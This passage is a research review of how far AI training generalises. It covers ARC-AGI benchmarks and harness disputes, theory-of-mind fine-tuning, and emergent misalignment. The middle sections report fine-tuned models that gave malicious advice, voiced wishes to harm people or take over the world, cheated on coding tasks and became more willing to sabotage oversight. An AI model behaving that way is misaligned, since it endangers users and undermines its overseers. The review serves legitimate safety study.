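The early fine-tuning in step 1 was also crucial, so the models had plenty of help with the format. Practice on puzzles can even replace pretraining. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small transformer that started with random weights and trained for an hour and a half on the puzzles alone, including the examples of the test puzzles but not their answers. It solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, but only 7% in ARC-AGI-2. Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. In the terms of the subspace studies, ARC-AGI-1 mostly tests new combinations of old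 ingredients, so it is a weaker test of new concepts than its reputation suggests.

### OpenAI's o3

In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles when it worked through each puzzle 6 times. It scored 87.5% when it worked through each one 1,024 times, which took about 172 times as much computing power. The model reasoned at length before answering, but its weights stayed fixed during the test, so the result was good evidence that a model could solve these puzzles without test-time training.

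The result was weaker evidence of how o3 handles unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested version on 75% of the public training puzzles, but gave no further details. The rules allowed training on these puzzles, which are meant to teach the format, but nobody could tell how well o3 would have done without that training.

The version that OpenAI released in April 2025 gives a partial answer. OpenAI said it had not trained this one on ARC data, and it scored 53% at medium reasoning effort. The drop from 75.7% doesn't measure the effect of the puzzles, because the released model also used less computing power and OpenAI had adapted it for use in products. Still, 53% is about ten times GPT-4o's score, so deliberate training on the puzzles can't explain the whole improvement. (The puzzles had been freely available online since 2019, so some of them may have been in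 the pretraining text anyway.)

### ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format and made the rules harder. Some of its puzzles combine several rules, or apply a rule only in certain contexts. Others define their own symbols. For example, a key at the edge of the grid may show that a shape with two holes stands for one colour and a shape with three holes for another. This is semantic novelty on a small scale, because these symbols have no meaning outside the puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* reports that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two solved it without training.

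*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reported that o3 scored 3%. The later scores for commercial models come from ARC Prize's running list, *Results*, and its analysis of the 2025 competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the latest competition score.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| Late 2025 | Best competition entry | 24% |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% |
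| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 89.2% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Best competition entry | 91.25% |

The competition entries run without internet access on limited hardware, so they can't call a commercial model or look anything up. They may train on the examples in each test puzzle, whereas the commercial models answer with fixed weights. Both groups have now passed 90%, so a system can reach that level without changing its weights during the test.

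Practice on similar puzzles is harder to dismiss. Faisal mentions a model with just 76 million parameters that scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard after training from scratch. Such a model has almost no general knowledge, yet its score is about twelve times o3's. Specialised training alone can therefore raise a score from 3% to 36%, so a rise of that size doesn't show that a system has become better at new tasks in general.

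ARC Prize also found signs that a commercial model had been trained on ARC material. ARC Prize's prompts give the grids as digits and don't mention the standard colours that replace those digits when people play the puzzles on a screen. In late 2025, a Google model still named the correct colours in its reasoning. It could only have learned which colour goes with each digit from ARC material in its training data. Knowing that 3 is green doesn't solve a puzzle, but a model that has learned this much about the format has probably also learned what sort of rule to expect.

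### Games with no stated rules

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize (2026) released on 25 March 2026, replaces the format of its predecessors with hundreds of turn-based games made by human designers. The games come with no instructions, stated rules or stated goals. Each turn, the agent receives a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours and a list of permitted actions. It has to work out what the actions do and what counts as winning, then use what it has learned on harder levels. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nothing in the display identifies the guards as such.

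The score compares how many actions an agent and people need. In ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, members of the public each had a single attempt at games they had never seen. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it, and an agent scores 100% if it matches the baseline on every level of every game.

ARC Prize says that humans score 100%, meaning that people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the game logs that the average tester scored 48%.

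ARC Prize now tests the strongest models with two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every company and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the provider adapter, also uses the company's own methods for preserving a model's private reasoning between moves and summarising long histories. The scores below are for hidden games.

| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
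|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March 2026 | 0.26% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

The 30.2% is from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the figures for GPT-6 Astra are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. For Fable 5.2 on the standard harness, Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives 79% and Faisal gives 81.2%. ARC Prize lists Fable 5.2's 97.7% without naming the harness, but the score presumably comes from the adapter because it is so far above the standard one.

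GPT-6 Astra solved the games by building a symbolic model of each one. It kept notes in its own shorthand on the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player is carrying nothing. At its highest reasoning effort, with the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

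Before the launch, ARC Prize predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI, because a model might need far more exploration even when it eventually won. It now says this is still true of brute-force approaches, but that the strongest models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game's mechanics.

### The argument over memory

The low early scores were partly due to the test's design. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) pointed out that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it largely had to work out its plan again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

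When OpenAI kept the model's reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. ARC Prize replied, according to The Decoder, that a fair comparison between companies requires a standard set-up without provider-specific settings. It later began publishing scores from both kinds of set-up, though it still thinks a truly general system should succeed with the standard one.

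Both sides have a point. The standard harness is better for ranking companies' models against one another, but the adapter's scores are more relevant to the claim about similarity. A person playing these games remembers what they were thinking a minute ago, and nobody regards that as outside help. The adapter gives the model no rules or goals and doesn't change its weights.

### What closed the gap

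ARC Prize ran the commercial models with fixed weights, so weight changes during the test can't explain their scores. The competition entries are more informative because their methods are public. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent, built on an open Alibaba model, that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3. The agent tried short sequences of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. It never trained on the test games. However, one version used weights that Frieder had trained beforehand by reinforcement learning, so practice at such games may still have helped.

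Longer reasoning may have helped o3, but its two scores on ARC-AGI-1 don't show this, because the extra computing power went into more attempts at each puzzle and not into longer ones. For GPT-6 Astra, the amount of reasoning made little difference with the adapter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
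| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

A model that scores 96.7% with reasoning set to "none" doesn't need long deliberation before each move. That row also complicates OpenAI's explanation. With reasoning switched off, there should be little or no private reasoning to preserve, but the adapter still raised the score by 61 points. Most of that gain probably came from a better record of the game so far, or from what the model wrote openly between moves. On the standard harness, more effort generally helped, perhaps because the model had to work out the game again each time. (Nobody has explained why "none" beat "low" there.)

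GPT-6 Astra combined a better harness with a much better model. The harness clearly has a large effect, since the same weights scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far, because the harness can't explain why the best standard score rose from 0.26% in March to about 80% in November. Preserved reasoning and summaries also helped the older GPT-5.6 Sol much less, and it reached only 38.3% on the public games with them.

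A more elaborate harness did get high scores from older models. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* describes a harness in which models write each game's mechanism as a program, check it against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, up from 13.3% with the official one. A pair of Claude models reached 99%. The models evidently had the abilities the games required, and their low scores came mostly from how they used those abilities.

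But these were public games, which designers can study while they build a harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues also reran any game that scored below 80, using a stronger model or setting, and kept the better result. A harness fitted to some games can fail on others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, up from zero without it, but on another game it scored zero with or without the harness. The entrant behind one prize-winning notebook told ARC Prize that results on the public games did not reliably predict scores on the hidden ones.

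None of this evidence rules out the last explanation, that training on similar puzzles and games made the format familiar. GPT-6 Astra appeared more than five months after ARC-AGI-3, which was ample time for OpenAI to create practice games, and OpenAI has not published its training data. A model can't have memorised solutions to the hidden games, but it could score well on them after practising on thousands of others with similar mechanics.

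The results on older formats make this worry more serious. In July, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness accounts for part of that difference, but even with OpenAI's settings the model did far worse on games than on static puzzles. Four months later, Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at one kind of unfamiliar puzzle is evidently a poor guide to skill at another, as the sceptics say.

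ARC Prize describes GPT-6 Astra as a step change and as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not as artificial general intelligence. It notes that the games have fixed, predictable mechanics and definite endings, unlike most of the real world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, takes a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026). He calls the system impressive and its symbolic models a vindication, since he has argued for years that AI needs them. His main question is how robust this ability is outside tasks with checkable answers, which ARC-AGI-3 can't test because all its games have such answers.

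### Whether a published test stays new

ARC Prize tries hard to keep its test material secret. It publishes some puzzles for practice, sends a semi-private set to commercial models, and reserves a fully private set for competition entries that run offline. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's terms would have allowed the company to retain the questions.

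Keeping the test puzzles secret stops developers from preparing for those particular puzzles, but once the format is public, they can prepare for puzzles of that kind. Chollet's condition excludes such preparation. A hidden puzzle in a familiar format therefore tests at most broad generalisation, even if the format tested something closer to extreme generalisation when it first appeared.

The scores from the first days of each version, which seem to be the best evidence, were close to zero partly because the designers choose tasks that current models fail. They show that the models of the time failed some new tasks, not that they failed new tasks in general. Games by other designers avoid this problem. OpenAI points to a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*. The game came out after the model's training data ended, although it is the sequel to one that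 is widely discussed online.

ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will require solvers to come up with new ideas, whereas the existing versions require them to find and apply rules that somebody else made up. The most useful scores will come from models whose training ended before the format was public, tested with a harness that keeps their memory intact. Practice on the new format could not explain a high score from such a model. If scores start low and rise only with later models, it will again be hard to tell whether the rise comes from practice or better general ability.

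## Fine-tuned models tested on other kinds of task

Training models on ARC-style puzzles makes them better at ARC-style puzzles. According to the claim about similarity, further training is the remedy for any new kind of task, so it matters how far the effects of training spread. Experiments have found both very narrow and very broad effects. In one, training on some stories did not improve a model's performance on very similar stories. In another, training on computer code led models to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

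### Stories about what people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, including when they are wrong. In the classic test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, then Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally will look in the basket because she didn't see Anne move it.

Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, tried to teach this ability to an open Alibaba model with 7 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. The training questions came from three collections:

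- HiToM has stories built from templates, in which characters enter rooms, leave them and move objects.
- FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, so that some of them miss what the others say.
- ExploreToM has stories that its designers generated to be difficult for language models.

Sarangi and Salam trained seven versions of the model, one for each combination of collections, using 900 examples from each collection. They tested every version on a fourth collection, OpenToM, whose stories are also modelled on Sally and Anne. They also tested each version on FANToM questions that ask for a list of characters, such as everyone who knows a certain fact, instead of a choice between two answers.

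| Trained on | HiToM | FANToM | ExploreToM | OpenToM | FANToM lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 44.4% | 27.0% | 57.5% | 59.2% | 43.0% |
| HiToM | 82.9% | 18.5% | 56.9% | 59.9% | 45.8% |
| FANToM | 41.7% | 91.5% | 54.4% | 59.9% | 40.9% |
| ExploreToM | 37.1% | 14.5% | 85.1% | 60.0% | 43.2% |
| All three | 81.2% | 92.0% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 41.8% |

Each version improved greatly on the collections it trained on but hardly at all on the others. All seven scored between 56.9% and 61.8% on OpenToM. The test had about 600 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance. The results on the list questions are stronger evidence of this limit, because those questions concern the same kind of conversation as the FANToM training questions. A model that had learned to keep track of who knew what should have been able to answer in either form.

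### What the model probably learned

HiToM questions come in four orders. A first-order question asks where Ann thinks the apple is, a second-order one asks where Ben thinks Ann thinks it is, and so on. Sarangi and Salam left fourth-order questions out of the main training set.

| | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
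| Trained on orders 1 to 3 | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Trained on order 4 only | 35.0% | 52.5% | 73.3% | 85.8% |

A trained model scored 94.2% on a kind of question that never appeared in its training, but Sarangi and Salam argue that it generalised poorly. They conclude that it was "hacking" the stories, which means exploiting regularities in the templates. A solver who worked through the beliefs one at a time would be less accurate on deeper questions, as the untrained model generally was, but the trained model was more accurate on them. Training on the deepest questions alone also nearly halved the model's accuracy on the simplest ones.

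They don't identify the regularity, but there is a plausible candidate. Suppose several people watch an apple being moved from place to place and leave one by one. The answer to "Where does Ann think Ben thinks Carl thinks Dora thinks the apple is?" depends only on where it was when the first of those four left. The more people a question names, the earlier the first of them tends to have left. A model that usually answers with one of the apple's early locations would therefore do best on fourth-order questions and badly on first-order ones, as this model did. Nobody has checked whether it used this shortcut.

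The study tested one small model, so its results are weak evidence of what reinforcement learning does to a frontier model. They do show that fine-tuning can fail to help with a new task even when a person would say it involves the same skill. Test-time training avoids this problem by training the model on examples from the puzzle it has to solve.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

Jan Betley and colleagues reported nearly the reverse in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. For example, one program that should only copy a file also lets anyone on the computer change the copy. The researchers then asked the model ordinary questions, such as what a user who had had enough of their husband should do. Some of its answers were malicious, and some included statements about wanting to harm people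 or take over the world. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour across unrelated ones.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions. But Betley and colleagues had picked those questions because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better estimate of how often the model misbehaved in general.

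*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls from the original experiment. Neither training on secure code nor training on insecure code requested for educational purposes had this effect. The second control is more informative because the model still learned to write code with security flaws. A teacher who shows a class a security flaw is being helpful, unlike a programmer who slips one into a customer's software. So the effect seems to depend on what the answers imply about the person giving them.

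Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside programming. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. The model became broadly misaligned in every case. After training on bad car advice, for example, it suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

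Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, when the reward favoured wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues infer that the training drew on something the model already contained.

### The persona explanation

Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice has to make bad advice more probable, and an easy way to do that is to strengthen a villainous character, which also makes the character's other habits more probable.

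To test this, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which ideally corresponds to something recognisable. Theirs had 2.1 million features, and the search had three steps:

1. They compared the activity of each feature before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept 1,000 whose activity had increased.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o to see whether it became harmful, and weakened them in the misaligned models to see whether they improved.
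3. They looked up the texts that activated the most influential features.

Ten features stood out. The strongest, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports similar results for four open models. Strengthening single features in those models produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues also searched a million web documents for the features' origins and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

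These interventions are good evidence that such features help to cause the behaviour, but it is more doubtful that one shared character explains all of it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found the pattern of internal activity associated with harmful answers in a model trained on insecure code, then removed that pattern from a model trained on bad medical advice. If both models had relied on the same character, the medical model should have improved. Instead, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 4.5% to 15.3%. Removing the medical model's own pattern reduced the rate to 1.3%.

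Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training examples while keeping the content, such as by turning medical advice into code. Misalignment fell by about half on average, which is hard to explain if only the character behind the answers matters. Other evidence suggests that the mechanisms in separately fine-tuned models partly overlap. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports three components of the attention mechanism that appear at the same locations in such models and whose activity is partly interchangeable.

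Good behaviour spreads across topics too. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 samples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training it instead on a similar amount of correct health advice, a topic unrelated to the insecure code, reduced the score to 0.5%.

### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained each of 12 open models on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. They counted only the difference between the two versions. Their test consists of 240 unfinished sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. DeepSeek-V3.1 completed that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with "track them down and confront them with a gun" after training on insecure code.

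Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both training runs, and each has more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the affected models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable, so stopping training early usually prevented it. These results make misalignment look less like an inevitable consequence of bad data, but frontier models are large, so the link with size is a reason not to dismiss it.

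Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a much worse effect than fine-tuning on code. It misaligned all 12 models, and stopping early could not prevent this without giving up more than a tenth of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that many of their test sentences concern harm and safety, which makes them closer in meaning to medical advice than to code. This supports the distance reading, because harmful behaviour spread more readily when the training data was closer in meaning to the test sentences.

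In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of misbehaviour in eight open models, using 13 sets of training data. Models with similar overall rates often misbehaved in very different ways, which a single misalignment score can hide. The researchers also warn that published rates depend on the choice of questions, the model that judges the answers, and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned.

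### The same training on neighbouring versions of a model

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took versions of the open model OLMo3 saved at different points in its pretraining and gave each the same insecure-code training. Some versions became more misaligned and others slightly safer, with no steady trend.

They found the same instability without fine-tuning. One of their prompts contains three solved sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then asks for 68 − 60. A model that follows the pattern answers 4, and one that does the subtraction answers 8. The 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo3 got 81% of such questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable.

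Each version was trained on only about 1% more data than the one before, with the new text drawn at random from the same mixture. The test questions were therefore almost exactly as far from the training data each time, by any measure based on the data alone, yet the ability disappeared and returned. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow methods compete for limited capacity inside the model, and that the most recent data can determine which one the model uses. Larger models also fluctuated, but less.

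Wen and colleagues adapted another of their tests from a follow-up that Betley and colleagues published in December 2025, on what they call "weird generalization". Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe this as narrow behaviour in the fine-tuning data that generalises to broader behaviour. Instead of fine-tuning the model, Wen and colleagues gave it a prompt listing about 90 to 100 harmless facts about an unnamed person, such as an alias, "Wolf", and a dog called Blondi. When asked for its name, every version of OLMo3 after 2 trillion training tokens answered "Hitler" about 90% of the time. Accuracy on further questions, such as the name of its doctor, swung between 20% and 95% from one version to the next.

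This shows that a model can piece together an identity from scattered facts, none of which is objectionable, but that it does so unreliably. It supports the December result only indirectly, because the weights didn't change. No one seems to have published an independent repetition of the fine-tuning experiment yet.

### Why this matters for safety

In emergent misalignment, the effects of fine-tuning spread beyond the kind of task in the training data, so developers who test a model only on the tasks they trained it for could miss the most serious change. A company that trains a model to write code, for example, would test its code and have no particular reason to ask it about marriage.

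Checking the training data helps, but it may not be enough. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, or 75% of the code was insecure. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a more extreme case. Researchers had a misaligned version of GPT-4.1 produce sequences of numbers, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still cause misalignment, even though they would have looked harmless to anyone reading them.

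Internal measurements may give earlier warning of misalignment than tests of behaviour. The toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though the model still scored zero for misalignment. It also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored zero on the main misalignment test, but it had become more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight. Wang and colleagues expect such cheating to matter more as models take on work that people find hard to check.

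### Does success on one unfamiliar test predict success on another?

Researchers often judge a fine-tuned model by one test that differs from its training data. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a second test would give the same result. They fine-tuned eight open models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, as in XNLI. Each model was trained on 128 examples from one of two collections and tested on seven other collections at many points during training.

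As a model improves at the task it is being trained on, it usually improves at related tasks too, which would make scores on all the tests rise together. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues predicted each test score from the model's accuracy on its training task at the same point in training, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. If the prediction was 70% and the model scored 74%, the difference was +4 points. They then calculated whether the differences on two tests tended to rise and fall together.

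The researchers found no stable pattern. For example, they compared results on SciTail, which draws on science exams, and RTE, a more general test. When they trained the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo2 on the more varied of the two training collections, better than expected results on SciTail went with worse than expected results on RTE (a correlation of −0.93). For the 32-billion-parameter version, the correlation was positive (+0.61), so better than expected results on the two tests tended to occur together.

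The collections all nominally test the same skill, but every model did poorly on at least one. After training on sentences based on image captions, the largest model in the older OPT family scored 86.0% on sentences from many other genres. It scored 49.7%, no better than guessing, on PAWS, which has pairs of sentences with nearly the same words but sometimes different meanings. SmolLM, a newer model with 3 billion parameters, was steadier across tests than an OPT model of similar size. The study covers one skill and no frontier models, so performance may become steadier as models improve.

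### Whether instruction tuning adds new abilities

Instruction tuning trains a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, so that it can respond to a request without examples. It may only make the model's existing abilities easier to use, rather than give it new ones. In *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*, Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) tested this by instruction-tuning 90 models and comparing them with the original base models, which received worked examples in their prompts.

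Fine-tuned and base models generally did well on the same tasks. On six tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the fine-tuned models solved only what the base models could also solve from examples. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that pretraining limits what both kinds of model can do.

The correlation is weak evidence for this, because a hard task is likely to be hard for any model, whatever the reason. The six tasks are better evidence, but they are few. The models came from the Llama 2 and Mistral families and had at most 13 billion parameters, and their tuning involved no reinforcement learning or long reasoning.

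If the conclusion holds more widely, this kind of fine-tuning can't supply a missing concept, because it only selects from what the model learned in pretraining. The persona explanation of emergent misalignment is also based on selection. As a further parallel, Schreiber and Goldstein mention that other researchers caused misaligned answers without fine-tuning, by putting bad medical or security advice in the prompt. This worked 2% to 17% of the time, while insecure code in the prompt had no effect. But fine-tuning can do more than select, since the small arithmetic models learned to handle zero from a few dozen added problems.

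### A better measure of similarity

In most of these studies, similarity of topic was a poor predictor of transfer. Training on stories about false beliefs didn't help models with other stories about false beliefs, but training on insecure code affected their answers about money and marriage. A defender of the distance reading could argue that insecure code and malicious advice are similar in a deeper sense than topic, but this argument is circular if the only evidence for that similarity is that training on one task affected the other.

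Li and colleagues show how to avoid this. Before any harmful fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity on the training prompts and on 822 questions from real users. They averaged the activity over the training prompts and measured how far the activity for each question lay from that average. They then fine-tuned the models and had another model score the harmfulness of their answers. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, so questions closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The correlation was −0.07 for the models without harmful training.

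This is some of the best evidence so far for the distance reading, though the figure probably overstates the strength of the relationship. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the variation that distance does not explain. They also reported the result from the network layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers gave similar results. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from activity before fine-tuning and could explain only 20% to 50% of the variation.

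When Li and colleagues reworded a question or added a few random tokens to the end, the harmfulness of the answers often changed considerably, and distance did not predict these changes either. They got better predictions by fitting a direction in the model's internal space to the harmfulness scores.

| Measure of similarity | Does it depend on the test results? | How well it predicted transfer |
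|---|---|---|
| Shared topic or skill | No | Poorly |
| Researchers' categories of task (Bigoulaeva and colleagues) | No | In the expected direction, but not significantly |
| Distance inside the original model (Li and colleagues) | Only for the choice of layer | Well for different questions, not for rewordings |
| Direction fitted to harmfulness scores (Li and colleagues) | Yes | Moderately well for rewordings |

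Using the fitted direction isn't strictly circular, because Li and colleagues fitted it to one set of questions and tested it on another. But fitting it requires fine-tuning the model and measuring the damage first, so the result can't support a claim about what similarity to the training data predicts in advance.

Distance inside the original model can support such a claim, but the claim then becomes that training spreads to whatever the model already represents as similar, which may be nothing like what a person would call similar. This spread is partly a consequence of how networks work, since a change in the weights tends to have similar effects on inputs that produce similar activity. Like Shepard's curve, the claim concerns how readily a behaviour spreads, not whether the behaviour is right for the new task.

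The theory-of-mind models would provide a good test of the distance explanation, because nobody chose the distance measure to fit their results. Researchers could measure how far the OpenToM questions lie from the HiToM stories in the original Alibaba model's internal representations, and compare that with the distance from the stories to the fourth-order questions, where training helped a lot. If the OpenToM questions are much further away, internal distance can explain a failure that similarity of topic could not. If they are just as close, the distance explanation fails in this case.

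## Models trained only on old texts

When a model's training data are secret, it is hard to measure how far a task lies from them. Researchers can more easily be sure that an idea is new to a model if all of its training texts were written before the idea was published. For example, a model trained only on texts written up to 1900 can't have read about special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, so researchers can test whether the model works out the theory by itself.

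The test needs a model trained from scratch, because a modern model can't reliably ignore what it learned from later texts. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which describes a Classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off date, cites research arguing that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronisms. The OpenAI model in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* recognised relativity from its formula even with every name replaced.

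### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Developers would train a model only on knowledge available up to 1911, then see whether it could come up with general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Hassabis offered the test as an indicator of true artificial general intelligence.

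The 1911 cut-off makes the test easier than it sounds. While writing a review article on relativity in 1907, Einstein realised that acceleration mimics gravity, and he published the idea in that article. The article could therefore be in the model's training data. The model would still have to find the right equations, which Einstein didn't find until November 1915, after a two-year detour caused by a mistaken assumption. A 1906 cut-off would also test whether the model could come up with the idea from which the theory starts.

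In May 2026, five researchers published a more formal procedure called the Einstein Test. An expert committee chooses a past breakthrough and collects what people knew before it, and the system may train on this material. The testers then describe the problems scientists faced at the time. The system can request experimental results, and a team of experts supplies any that people could have obtained then. The system passes if its theory is formally equivalent to the historical one or better than it.

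The testers' description could easily reveal too much. One of the proposal's own examples is to ask for an explanation of time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Nobody had observed this effect in 1905, and it is a consequence of special relativity, so the question itself contains part of the answer. The proposal warns testers about such hints but doesn't explain how to avoid them.

### talkie and the Python test

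The largest historical model so far is talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, a cutoff they chose because earlier works are out of copyright in the United States. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computing power, but on recent web pages.

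Comparing talkie with its twin helps separate the effects of old text from those of small size. The twin did better on standard knowledge tests, but removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language understanding and work with numbers.

Levine and colleagues also gave talkie, and smaller models of both kinds, a standard set of short exercises in Python, a programming language from about 1990. The prompt contained a few other Python functions as examples. No digital computer existed when talkie's texts were written, so any success had to come from in-context learning. One exercise involves a cipher that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet. The model received the function that encodes a message and had to write the one that decodes it. These are the lines that matter:

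```
encode:  chr(((ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
decode:  chr(((ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26) + ord("a"))
```

Here `ord` turns a letter into a number, and subtracting the number for "a" makes "a" equal to 0 and "z" equal to 25. `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, so the alphabet starts again after "z", and `chr` turns the result back into a letter. The first line turns "cat" into "hfy". The second, which talkie wrote, differs only in having a minus instead of a plus, and it turns "hfy" back into "cat".

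Levine and colleagues say this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but they counted an exercise as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct. A model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. A model that copies the encoding line and sometimes changes a character could find the right answer by luck, since there are few sensible characters to change.

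The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. Every correct program they wrote was either a single line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a small change to an example in the prompt.

The gap is hard to interpret because the modern models had seen code in training, and nobody disputes that prior exposure to Python helps. A modern twin trained on web text with the code removed would be a fairer comparison. The successes are also stronger evidence that the models can handle new notation than that they can handle new concepts, because people had used ciphers, and had known that subtraction undoes addition, for centuries before 1931.

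### Machina Mirabilis

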